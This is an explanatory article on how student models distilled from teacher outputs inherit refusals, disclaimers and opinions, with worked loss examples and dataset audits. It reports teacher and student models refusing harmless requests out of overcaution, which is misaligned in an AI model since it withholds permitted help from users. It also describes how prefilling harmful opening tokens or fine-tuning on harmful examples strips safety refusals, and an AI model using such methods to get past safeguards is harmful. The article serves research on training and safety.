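# How student models inherit refusals and values from the models that write their training data

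## Training one model on another model's answers

Distillation means training one language model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In the simplest case, a developer collects a large set of requests, sends them to the teacher and trains the student to reproduce the answers. The student usually gains some of the teacher's skill for a small fraction of what the teacher cost to build. It can also pick up traits the developer never asked for, such as stock phrases, leanings on contested questions and a habit of declining certain requests. In 2023, developers trained several widely used open models on answers from ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had launched the previous November, and some of those models refused requests much as ChatGPT did.

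Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation, or training one model on another's answers, as widely used and legitimate, and notes that leading AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The disputes are about distilling another company's model. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, but some developers do it anyway. Elon Musk testified in the spring of 2026 that his company xAI had done so to some extent, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation from American models had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Distillation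 can involve little text; in 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples, and used these to further train a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

### From base model to chat model

Developers build a chat model in stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text taken mostly from the web. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives the example of completing "instead of turning left, she turned ___". By doing this over billions of sentences, the model learns grammar, many facts, some ability to reason, and some of the biases in the text.

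The result is a base model, which continues text without any particular tendency to answer it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, an instruction in French to write a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more instructions in French to write stories about other things, which is a reasonable guess about what would follow such a sentence on a web page but useless as an answer.

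In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model further on example requests, each paired with an answer to imitate. A collection of these pairs is called an instruction dataset, and it is far smaller than the pretraining corpus. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts for this stage. The student models of 2023 were fine-tuned on tens of thousands of examples, starting from a base model pretrained on about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

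OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstration answers and compare outputs, which is slow and expensive. In distillation, a model writes the demonstration answers instead.

### The fine-tuning loss

A language model works through text one token at a time. At each position it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Let $x$ stand for the request, $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ for the tokens of the teacher's answer, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that the student assigns when its internal parameters have the values $\theta$. The loss on one example, in the standard form that Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, write out, is

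$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

For each answer, the loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities that the student gave its tokens, each conditioned on the request and the answer so far. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average loss over the dataset. Pretraining uses the same loss at a much larger scale, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out. Fine-tuning uses different text and sums the loss only over the answer, with the request serving as context.

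Every token the teacher wrote is a target, so a disclaimer counts toward the training loss just as a fact does. Xie and colleagues call the target at each position "one-hot", meaning that it assigns probability 1 to the token in the data and 0 to every other token in the vocabulary. Standard fine-tuning therefore treats each token as the only correct continuation, although most answers could have opened in many other ways.

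In a made-up example, the request is for the capital of Australia, and the teacher's answer opens with "As an AI language model" before giving Canberra. A base model might give "As" a probability of 0.01 as the first word, for a loss of about 4.6. When it reaches the city's name, it might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1. Xie and colleagues also give the gradient, which sets the size of the correction. For each token, it is the predicted probability minus the target probability, so the correction is 0.99 for "As" and 0.1 for "Canberra". Fine-tuning makes the largest corrections where the base model was unlikely to write what the teacher wrote, so here it changes the opening phrase much more than the fact, which the base model already had.

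*ProFit* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem. It argues that forcing a model towards a single reference answer makes the model overfit to "non-core expressions", and that the tokens to which a model gives low probability are mostly replaceable wording. Leaving those tokens out of the loss beat ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. The method may not do much about disclaimers, though, because a phrase that recurs in thousands of answers soon stops being improbable, and the method would then keep it in the loss.

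The student's developer often has only the teacher's text. Someone who runs the teacher can train the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities at each position, which show how likely the teacher was to write something else. A customer who buys the teacher's answers sees only one per request. If the teacher would refuse a borderline request three times in ten, the saved answer is either a complete refusal or a complete reply, and it doesn't show how likely the other was. The student can still learn the proportion from many similar requests, because the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

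That holds for requests like those in the dataset. For requests unlike any of them, the formula doesn't determine the student's behaviour, which depends instead on how the student generalises. Much of the disagreement about inherited safety is about what students do with these unfamiliar requests.

### How ChatGPT came to refuse

ChatGPT's refusals came from people and from company policy. The main training method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Ouyang and colleagues had described for ChatGPT's predecessor, InstructGPT. After supervised fine-tuning, contractors rank several of the model's outputs for the same request. A reward model learns from these rankings to predict which output the contractors would prefer. Developers then train the chat model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

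This procedure makes a model refuse only if the people giving the feedback favour refusals. InstructGPT mostly did as the user asked, even where that could lead to harm. Ouyang and colleagues called this perhaps its greatest limitation and wrote that they planned to explore using the same techniques to make models refuse. In November 2022, OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a model that could "reject inappropriate requests". Human reviewers rated its outputs under company guidelines that ranged from the specific, such as "do not complete requests for illegal content", to the broad, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". The guidelines even gave wording for a refusal. Kopytoff (2023) reported in *‘I can’t answer that’* that a user who asked for pornography should get the reply "I can't answer that".

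Not all of ChatGPT's caution was intended. In its launch post, OpenAI listed as a fault the model's habit of restating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. The company blamed over-optimisation against the reward model and biases in the training data, since trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. It also warned that training for more caution made the model decline questions it could answer correctly. InstructGPT also hedged when Ouyang and colleagues asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, replying that there was no way to predict this accurately. They suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility. In February 2023 OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT sometimes wrongly refused requests and sometimes answered ones it should have refused.

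A student model gets the teacher's answers but not the guidelines, rankings or reward model that shaped them. A refusal that follows a considered rule and a refusal that is a side effect of overcautious training appear in the data as the same sort of text, and the loss weights them equally. The student's developer had little more information. OpenAI published part of its reviewer guidelines, on political and controversial topics, in February 2023, and released the first draft of a general account of how its models should behave in May 2024, with *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024).

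### The student models of 2023

Meta's release of LLaMA gave outside researchers a family of base models good enough to fine-tune, and three student models followed within about two months. In March 2023, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started from 175 human-written examples and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (an instruction-following model, distinct from ChatGPT) generate 52,000 instructions with answers for under $500. Training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them cost under $100 more. At the end of the month, the Vicuna Team (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted to the website ShareGPT. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost around $300. In April, *WizardLM* (2023) had ChatGPT rewrite Alpaca's instructions over four rounds into harder or rarer ones and write all the answers. It then trained the 7-billion-parameter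 LLaMA on a sample of 70,000 examples.

None of these researchers set out to teach their models to refuse. Taori and colleagues stated that they had not designed adequate safety measures and that Alpaca was unfit for general use. The Vicuna Team wrote that they had not optimised their model enough to guarantee safety, and relied on OpenAI's moderation tool to screen user inputs to the public demo. If such a model declined a request, the teacher's answers were the most likely source of that behaviour.

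### Wording, decision and opinion

A student model can inherit at least three different things from its teacher in this way, and people often conflate them as "alignment" or "censorship".

Wording is the most obvious trait a student model inherits. It includes stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", as well as the tone, length and layout of answers. Alpaca provided early evidence that style carries over. Taori and colleagues noticed that its answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, and attributed this to the shorter outputs of text-davinci-003, the model that generated its training data.

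A student can learn which requests its teacher declines separately from how the teacher words its refusals. It might open with the teacher's disclaimer and then help with anything, or it might decline the same requests in phrases the teacher never used. Because the loss rewards reproducing the teacher's text, a student that has learned the phrase may not have learned the rule behind it. It may have learned a cruder rule, such as declining any request that contains an alarming word.

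When the teacher does answer, its opinions show in which considerations it mentions, which side it favours and what it treats as settled. A dataset can be full of these opinions without containing a single refusal. Opinions and refusals are sometimes hard to distinguish. When ChatGPT followed the guideline about controversial topics and declined to take sides, one reader would call the answer a refusal and another would call it a political stance. Eric Hartford, a developer who removed refusals from such datasets, wrote in *Uncensored Models* that open models had learned from ChatGPT how to refuse, when to refuse and how to word it, and had also taken on its political bias.

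Inherited wording, decisions and opinions each need a different test. A text search will find inherited wording. Finding inherited decisions requires sending the student both harmful and harmless requests and counting the ones it declines, preferably including kinds of request that the dataset never covered. Testing for opinions requires something more like a survey. Deleting every answer that contains a stock phrase changes the wording in the dataset, and also changes the decisions and opinions in it by an unknown amount.

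Anthropic asserts, without giving measurements, that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. Hartford complained that the models of 2023 had inherited too many. Both could be right, because fine-tuning pushes a student only towards tokens that are in the data, and the data differed. The campaigns that Anthropic describes mainly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, which seldom call for a refusal, while the 2023 datasets drew on open-ended requests of every kind. However, a trait can sometimes pass through data that does not display it, so the visible content of the data may not fully determine how the student behaves. It is not yet known whether text alone, without the policy and feedback that shaped it, can give a student safety behaviour that holds up on kinds of requests missing from the data.

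## How refusals and disclaimers enter an instruction dataset

UltraChat is a 2023 instruction dataset of 1.47 million conversations, with both sides written by ChatGPT. In one, the user asks how satellite images help with environmental monitoring. The answer opens "As an AI language model, I do not have personal opinions or beliefs", though the user hadn't asked for an opinion, and then lists uses of satellite images. The disclaimer is in the dataset because ChatGPT wrote it and a program saved it, and refusals get into such datasets the same way.

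### From request to stored row

Two copies of ChatGPT wrote the conversations in UltraChat, according to the dataset's description on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. UltraChat's builders chose not to take requests from the internet, partly for privacy. One copy had instructions to imitate a human user and wrote the opening question. The other answered, the first wrote a follow-up, and so on for several rounds. A program stored each conversation as one line in a file, with an identification number and the messages in order. The line has no field for whether an answer was a refusal, or for the reason.

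The builders did some filtering, but many disclaimers remained. In the first 36 conversations of one copy, 11 of the opening answers include the phrase "as an AI language model", though the proportion may differ in the rest of the file. All 11 questions are harmless. Three ask what the model thinks or feels, and one asks for the most popular phone brand "these days", so a warning about old information is reasonable there. Most of the others are like the satellite question. Only one answer is a real refusal. The simulated user asked how "this textbook" compares with others on the subject, but there was no textbook, so ChatGPT apologised and asked for the subject, and that reply went into the dataset as an example to imitate.

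A model generated most of the requests in Alpaca, while Vicuna's came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Developers can also reuse requests from an existing dataset and replace the answers. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) took requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two collections of real conversations with chatbots, and used newer open models from OpenAI and Alibaba to answer them. This removes the old teachers' refusals, but the new teachers may decline some of the same requests in their own way.

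Some refusals never enter the dataset because the provider blocks the request before the model writes anything. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, of 7,664 test requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a separate classifier blocked 794 and the model wrote refusals to 790. The customer may get only an error message when a request is blocked. In an example from *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), Microsoft's Azure service returned an error code and a note about its content policy. A data pipeline that skips failed calls would drop these requests without recording them. The student's training data would then contain fewer refusals than the teacher's users encounter, and the missing ones could include some of the clearest cases.

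### "Cannot" and "should not"

Teacher models refuse harmful requests, but they can also refuse harmless ones with similar wording. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) contrasts "How do I shoot someone?" with "Where can I shoot a good photo?", and an overcautious teacher may decline both. Teachers often respond to requests for opinions or feelings with a disclaimer, sometimes followed by an answer. They also refuse tasks they can't do, such as opening a web page, drawing a picture or reporting yesterday's news.

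*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed study of refusals in public training data, divides them into two families. In a "should not" refusal, the teacher model declines because of a rule, as when a user asks for tips on shoplifting, and the student's developer may not share that rule. In a "cannot" refusal, the teacher lacks the ability or the information to answer, which may not be true of the student. If a developer gives the student a search tool, for example, the student learns something false from any answer in which the teacher says it can't browse the web.

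Von Recum and colleagues use 16 labels, including "not a refusal" and "unclear". The "should not" labels cover requests that conflict with the developer's instructions, break the law, seek hazardous information, infringe intellectual property, invade privacy or ask for sexual or offensive material. The "cannot" labels cover missing channels, such as a way to produce images, as well as missing skills and requests that make no sense. They also cover missing information, including events after the training data ended, things nobody knows and context the user forgot to supply. Another label, "missing identity", presumably covers "I do not have personal opinions".

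The categories used to label refusals overlap. For example, a model with no image generator has two reasons to decline a request for a graphic picture. To test how well people could tell the reasons apart, researchers had four annotators independently label 501 refusals chosen for variety. All four agreed on a single category in 27% of cases, and in 10.2% they named four or more categories between them. They disagreed partly because many refusals were a single short sentence that gave no reason, so the annotators had to infer it from the request, as does a student model trained on such a refusal.

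The usual wording makes the two families of refusal even harder to tell apart, because both use "I can't". When asked for code for a Trojan horse, Zephyr, a student model from 2023, apologised "as an AI language model", said it was not capable of writing code, and then outlined how a malicious developer would go about it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, count this as a refusal based on lack of ability, although Zephyr could write code and the likelier reason for refusing was the potential harm.

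Even requests written to separate "cannot" refusals from "should not" refusals don't always do so. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), which calls the two kinds knowledge-based and safety-based, started with 600 candidate pairs of requests, each pair meant to set off one refusal of each kind. A rule-based filter and a check by GPT-5 left 384 pairs.

Von Recum and colleagues also trained classifiers to sort refusals automatically. They generated 8,000 artificial refusals for each of 13 categories and fitted a simple statistical model to numerical representations of the text. It chose the human majority's category 52.47% of the time, against about 8% for random guessing. Mistral Large, the best of the large language models they tried, did so 52.10% of the time. They could not include OpenAI's o1 in the comparison because it often refused to classify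 the refusals. The small classifier costs about half a cent per thousand refusals, compared with about $10 for GPT-4o. It is probably accurate enough to give a rough profile of a very large dataset, but not to decide what to do with any single row.

### How many refusals the datasets hold

Good counts of refusals are scarce. Von Recum and colleagues started with refusals found by hand and with a language model, then searched public datasets for answers with similar numerical representations. They had a language model check the candidates and repeated the process with the enlarged set. They collected the following numbers from each dataset.

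| Dataset | Who wrote the answers | Refusals collected |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Many different chatbots | 4,894 |
| OpenOrca | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 1,315 |
| Natural Instructions | People, for language-processing tasks | 1,182 |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT | 884 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 120 |
| Dolly | Employees of the company Databricks | 27 |

These add up to 8,422, slightly fewer than the study's reported total of 8,650 refusals. They are minimums, because the search kept only the answers that most closely resembled refusals already found. For Alpaca, 120 refusals out of 52,000 answers is about 0.2%, but the true rate could be much higher. Alpaca plausibly has few refusals, since its teacher was not ChatGPT, but this search can't establish that.

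The study also doesn't establish what share of the refusals in these datasets are "cannot" rather than "should not". That would take several annotators and a large random sample, which von Recum and colleagues judged infeasible. They did notice that none of the refusals they had collected answered a request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If that holds for the datasets as a whole, a student trained on them has no example of declining the requests that most worry safety researchers, and could refuse them only by generalising from refusals of milder requests.

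### How uniform a teacher's refusals can be

Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in 2024, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Of the 144 unexplained refusals they examined, 72% had the same text, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Most of the others differed by a word or a comma. Two of Meta's Llama models also had standard refusal sentences. A developer who had used GPT-4o as a teacher would have stored that model's standard sentence as the response to requests about weapons, fraud and self-harm alike.

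OpenAI's grading methods may partly explain GPT-4o's wording. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a rubric for sorting the model's answers to harmful requests, and its first class is a refusal containing only an apology starting with "I" and a statement of inability. A grader that rewards answers in that class would push a model towards one stock sentence. However, GPT-4o is a later model, and OpenAI doesn't give this as the reason for its wording.

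Newer models give reasons for refusing more often and vary their wording more. By GPT-5.3, from early 2026, bare refusals had fallen to 9% of the total, and 87% gave an ethical or legal reason. Across all 16 models, 70% of refusals gave such a reason and only 1% claimed a lack of ability. The requests were all harmful, so this doesn't show how often the models claim a lack of ability in ordinary use. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 0–4%.

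A dataset's refusals therefore depend a good deal on when its builders collected the answers and which teacher wrote them. Refusals with reasons aren't new, however. *Refuse without Refusal* examined a random sample of 256 answers from an older safety-training dataset and found that most of the refusals began with a stock phrase and then gave an explanation. Such explanations give a reason specific to the request, which GPT-4o's sentence never does.

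### An audit of a text-detection benchmark

People who assemble model-written text with some care still miss stock phrases. Researchers use DetectRL, a collection of 56,000 texts by four language models, to train and test software that detects machine-written text. Its makers built it much like an instruction dataset, by sending requests in bulk and saving the replies. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, searched it for telltale phrases and flagged 20,325 entries as possibly contaminated. They knew of no earlier work that had reported the problem.

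Only 2,184 of the flagged entries were refusals, or about 4% of the collection. About 16,200 were openings such as "Here is an abstract for the given title", and most of those came from Claude-instant, an early Anthropic model that began nearly 95% of its texts that way. The rest included stray words from the prompt and labels such as "[assistant]".

The number of refusals varied widely between models. Google's PaLM produced 1,703, Claude-instant produced 448, Llama 2 produced 27 and ChatGPT produced 6. In one batch of 700 creative writing tasks, PaLM refused 396. Dingfelder and Riess suspect that the human-written samples in those prompts contained something PaLM treated as harmful. So a dataset can end up with almost no refusals or more than a thousand, depending on the teacher model and even on the examples in the prompt, without anyone planning it.

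### What builders routinely clean out

Several builders removed refusals as bad data, without objecting to the policy behind them. *WizardLM* had ChatGPT rewrite instructions into harder ones, and counted a rewrite as a failure if the answer contained "sorry" and ran to fewer than 80 words, reasoning that such an answer usually meant the new instruction was too hard. The rule removes any short apology, including refusals on safety grounds, but keeps long moralising refusals and disclaimers that contain no apology.

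Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, discovered the disclaimers only after fine-tuning their model on the whole of UltraChat. The model prefaced answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They then applied several filters to select helpful responses and remove unwanted ones, which kept about 200,000 of the 1.47 million conversations. Because the filters also selected for helpfulness, the number removed doesn't show how many conversations had disclaimers. Some users wanted the same done for other models. In *sharegpt dataset* on Hugging Face, winglian asked for a Vicuna trained on data with fewer "as an AI model" replies.

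Recent open releases clean their data heavily, but mostly for faults other than refusals. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a fine-tuning set of 871,000 samples, filtered to remove endless repetition, harmful content, personal information, unnatural mixing of languages and text that overlapped with benchmarks. Refusals aren't on that list, although removing harmful content may also remove some harmful requests along with the refusals that answered them. *Rufus-Air* (2026) relies on public fine-tuning datasets and uses much of that data as released, so any refusals that earlier builders left in could remain in its training data.

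*Nemotron 3 Nano* removes some refusals from its training data and deliberately adds others. Its developers used an Alibaba model to translate training examples and dropped those where the model had said it was unable to translate the text. They added safety refusals by collecting unsafe requests and wrapping them in instructions that led the teacher to decline suitably, for instance by pointing to a helpline when the request concerned self-harm. They also found that some teachers' answers promoted nationalistic narratives, and deleted any that matched patterns such as "our nation" or "our values". NVIDIA's later *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) goes further in prescribing safety answers, basing them on an explicit response policy and including reasoning that identifies why a request may be unsafe.

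### What phrase matching misses and wrongly catches

Most efforts to count refusals and disclaimers in a dataset, or to remove them, start with a list of phrases. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) uses a list of 22 as a quick first signal and flags any answer that contains one of them. Some entries, such as "I'm unable", are fairly safe, but "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful" could also flag a history lesson on when child labour became illegal or a letter of apology that the user had asked for. Cleaning a dataset with such a list would remove good answers, and more of them on law, medicine and ethics than on cooking.

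A narrower list makes fewer such mistakes. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), a study of how refusals distort bias tests, searched for "I cannot", "I can't" and "I'm not able", and also flagged any answer under 50 characters. In one set of 360 answers from three small open models, this filter flagged 67, and a manual check confirmed that 63 were refusals. In a second set, it at first missed 20 of 91 refusals because they contained "can't" with a curly apostrophe and the filter searched for a straight one. All 20 were answers to questions about North Koreans. Missing them made the model appear to treat North Koreans and Americans almost alike, when it actually refused questions about North Koreans 1.76 times as often.

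Phrase lists also go out of date. The apology rates that Li and colleagues measured suggest that a list built around "sorry" would catch nearly all of GPT-4o's refusals but miss nearly all of GPT-5.3's. "As an AI" is no more reliable. In the same study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned its role or its non-human nature in 68% of refusals, while GPT-5.3 almost never did. Phrase lists can also miss indirect refusals, in which the model never plainly says it won't do the task. These made up about 10% of refusals in the study, and 31% for Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B.

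Answers that open with a disclaimer and then help are a problem for any method that sorts rows into refusals and non-refusals, because deleting the row loses a useful answer and keeping it teaches the student model the disclaimer. Kashif and colleagues recommend a third category for such answers, which made up 36 of 297 that they had not classed as refusals. The satellite answer in UltraChat belongs in this category.

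A dataset builder can delete only the unwanted sentence, as Dingfelder and Riess did for the "Here is" openings in DetectRL. Their rule removed everything from the matched phrase to the next full stop, question mark or colon. Sometimes this left part of the phrase behind, and sometimes it removed so much that the text became unusable. They checked for texts that were suspiciously short or that a detector still recognised easily, then had a language model redo them.

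Using a language model from the start avoids many of these errors, because it can judge whether the answer does what the user asked. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses a judge instructed to count an answer as a refusal if it deflects, only lectures or wanders off the subject, whatever its wording, and as compliance if it helps, even with warnings. Li and colleagues found that their judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with human labels of compliance on 95 of 100 answers. When they tried Claude Opus 4.8 as a second judge, Anthropic's filter blocked 5 of the 100, including requests about malware and drone attacks. Automatic judges can therefore fail on the rows where it matters most whether the teacher refused.

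## How a student learns to refuse from examples

A base model can already complete a refusal if someone writes the first few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports sending 330 harmful requests to two base models with no safety training, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and Gemma to 85.4%. The researchers then started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the models continue, and the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The models had probably learned in pretraining that text which opens with a refusal seldom goes on to help.

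A student therefore has little to learn about finishing a refusal. It mainly has to learn when to start one.

### Why the first few tokens matter most

Fine-tuning most strongly corrects a model's predictions for the tokens it least expected, and in a refusal those are mostly at the start. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability that two Llama base models gave to each next token in a refusal and a harmful answer to each of 256 harmful requests. For both kinds of answer, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off.

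They also worked out what this does to training. Suppose that, after some position, the base model always gives the next token in the data a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. At the start of training, the sensitivity of the model's later probabilities to its parameters $\theta$ then has a limit:

$$\left\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_t) \right\rVert < C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

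Here $C$ bounds how quickly the network's raw scores change with its parameters. As the base model gets closer to certainty, $\varepsilon$ shrinks and the later tokens contribute less to learning.

In the measurements, however, the probabilities levelled off at around 0.5, well short of 1. A token at 0.5 still gets a sizeable correction, so the proof describes an extreme case. Lyu and colleagues point out that there are many ways to continue a sentence with the same meaning, which suggests that the model mostly has wording left to learn at later positions. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) had already argued that the training signal is strong at early positions and decays at later ones.

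Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's safety-trained chat version of Llama-2-7B, opened 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues compared its token probabilities with the base model's along the text of harmful answers. The two models differed far more over the first few tokens than later on, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment. This pattern makes refusals easy to get around, because an attacker who supplies the first few tokens of a harmful answer can raise the rate of harmful completions from near zero to over 50%. It also makes refusals easy to remove. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and the probabilities of the opening tokens again changed most.

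Models trained on demonstration answers don't learn to stop partway through a harmful answer, partly because the examples never show it. People who write these examples don't start explaining how to commit a burglary and then refuse, and a teacher's saved refusals presumably have the same gap. When Qi and colleagues added examples that began with harmful text and then switched to a refusal, the model often became harder to attack.

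Lyu and colleagues argue that whether a model refuses depends on more than the opening of its answer. They inserted a short harmful phrase, such as "To make a bomb, you can", in the middle of a refusal and had the model continue. The model could then give harmful instructions, even after a long stretch of refusing. On this account, a model tends to continue whatever the latest text has begun, and the opening matters most in normal use because it usually sets the answer's direction.

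Most of this evidence comes from a few model families whose developers used human feedback as well as examples. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, accepts that some refusal behaviour is localised in parts of particular models but warns against concluding that safety as a whole is an added filter. The form of the training answers also matters. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request in writing before answering it. The difference from the model without this training is then spread across the assessment instead of being concentrated in the first few tokens.

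### An invented example: the word "kill"

Suppose the teacher refused 2% of the 10,000 requests in an instruction dataset (the numbers are invented). Forty of the requests contain the word "kill". The teacher refused the 30 about killing people or animals and answered the 10 about killing weeds or killing time. To keep the arithmetic simple, we only distinguish responses that open with an apology from those that don't.

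A student that ignored the request would give an apology a probability of 0.02 every time, and its average loss on the openings of these 40 answers would be about 2.9. If it learned only that "kill" goes with apologies, its best probability would be 0.75, the proportion of apologies among the 40 answers, and its average loss would fall to about 0.56. If it learned to tell the 30 requests that get apologies from the 10 that don't, its loss could fall close to zero.

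Training therefore rewards the better distinction, but 40 examples don't determine which distinction the student learns. It could learn to refuse requests to harm a living creature. It could also learn to apologise at "kill" unless the request mentions weeds or time, which fits the data equally well. If a user then asks how to kill a Linux process (stop a program), a student that learned the second rule is likely to apologise and then likely to refuse. If the developer has set the student to always choose the most probable token, it will apologise every time, even if the probability of an apology is only 0.75.

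A similar experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* started with 256 harmful requests and answers that explained the danger without a stock refusal. The researchers made five versions of this dataset, each adding a stock refusal to only the 51 or so answers whose requests contained one chosen word: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". They trained four base models on each version and tested them on 50 harmless requests per word.

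Adding refusals to the "kill" requests lowered compliance with harmless "kill" requests from 82% to 76% in Llama-3.1-8B, a difference of only three requests, and from 86% to 70% in Mistral-7B. In all 20 combinations of model and word, the student trained to refuse on a word complied least on that word of the five versions, or tied for least. Refusals on one word also lowered compliance on others. Llama's compliance with harmless "money" requests fell from 60% to 36% when the refusals were on "money", and to 42% when they were on any of the other four words. Stock refusals seem to make a student more cautious in general as well as around particular words.

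### How many refusals it takes

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) measured how a student's behaviour changes with the number of refusals in its training data. The researchers added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 rows from a cleaned version of Alpaca. The requests in the safety examples came from a set of hostile questions that Anthropic had collected, most of them reworded as instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, wrote the answers, most of which were refusals. The experiment therefore directly tests the distillation of ChatGPT's refusals, including the phrase "as an AI language model".

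Without added safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000, roughly 2–5% of the training data, were enough to reduce it substantially. The safety examples hardly affected capability. With 2,000 of them, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 77.1% on BoolQ, a reading test, and from 79.7% to 79.3% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

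Training on safety examples also led the student to refuse harmless requests. With 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the data, the student responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, which superficially resemble harmful requests. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few harmless requests of this kind.

The grammar of the examples also mattered. Some students were trained on safety examples phrased as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", and others on examples phrased as instructions. When given harmful instructions, such as "Write a guide to breaking into a house", the students trained on questions complied more often. The subject was the same, so some of what they had learned was tied to the form of the request.

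*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. However, the number needed depends on the kind of harmful prompt. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, repeated the comparison with LLaMA 7B. With 100 safety examples, the model gave harmful answers to only 4 of 100 malicious instructions but to 70 of 178 instructions to write hateful content. With 1,000 examples, it gave harmful answers to only 10 of those 178.

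These amounts are small enough that a student could get them by accident. Bianchi and colleagues note that models trained on ShareGPT inherited some of ChatGPT's guardrails, and that Vicuna refused to explain how to kill someone. The 884 refusals that von Recum and colleagues collected from ShareGPT are in the range that worked in this experiment, although they were spread through a larger dataset.

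### Harmless wording that triggers a refusal

Students can also associate refusing with wording that, unlike "kill", isn't alarming. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help making a fake testimonial video with actors posing as customers. If the training answer is a refusal, the student may associate refusing with fakery, but also with making a video or the words "Can you help me". The paper calls these harmless cues refusal triggers.

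To test for them, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training request and keep the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet legally and retrieve them. GPT-4o also wrote three more versions of each request, each less like the original. In the filing cabinet example, the least similar version asked only how to obtain documents safely from an office. The researchers then fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refused requests, on a mixture of refusals to harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones.

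Before this training, the model refused 3.6% of the harmless versions. Afterwards, with refusals making up a fifth of the weight in the loss, it refused 71.4% of them, and 45.4% of the loosest rewrites. When the loss counted only refusals, the model refused all of the closest versions and 96.4% of the loosest. The model therefore refused less often as the wording moved away from the training requests, but it still refused many of the loosest rewrites.

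Ordinary helpful examples did little to prevent this, probably because few resembled the harmful requests. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless requests made from the harmful ones, each paired with a helpful answer. The table gives results for the same Llama model.

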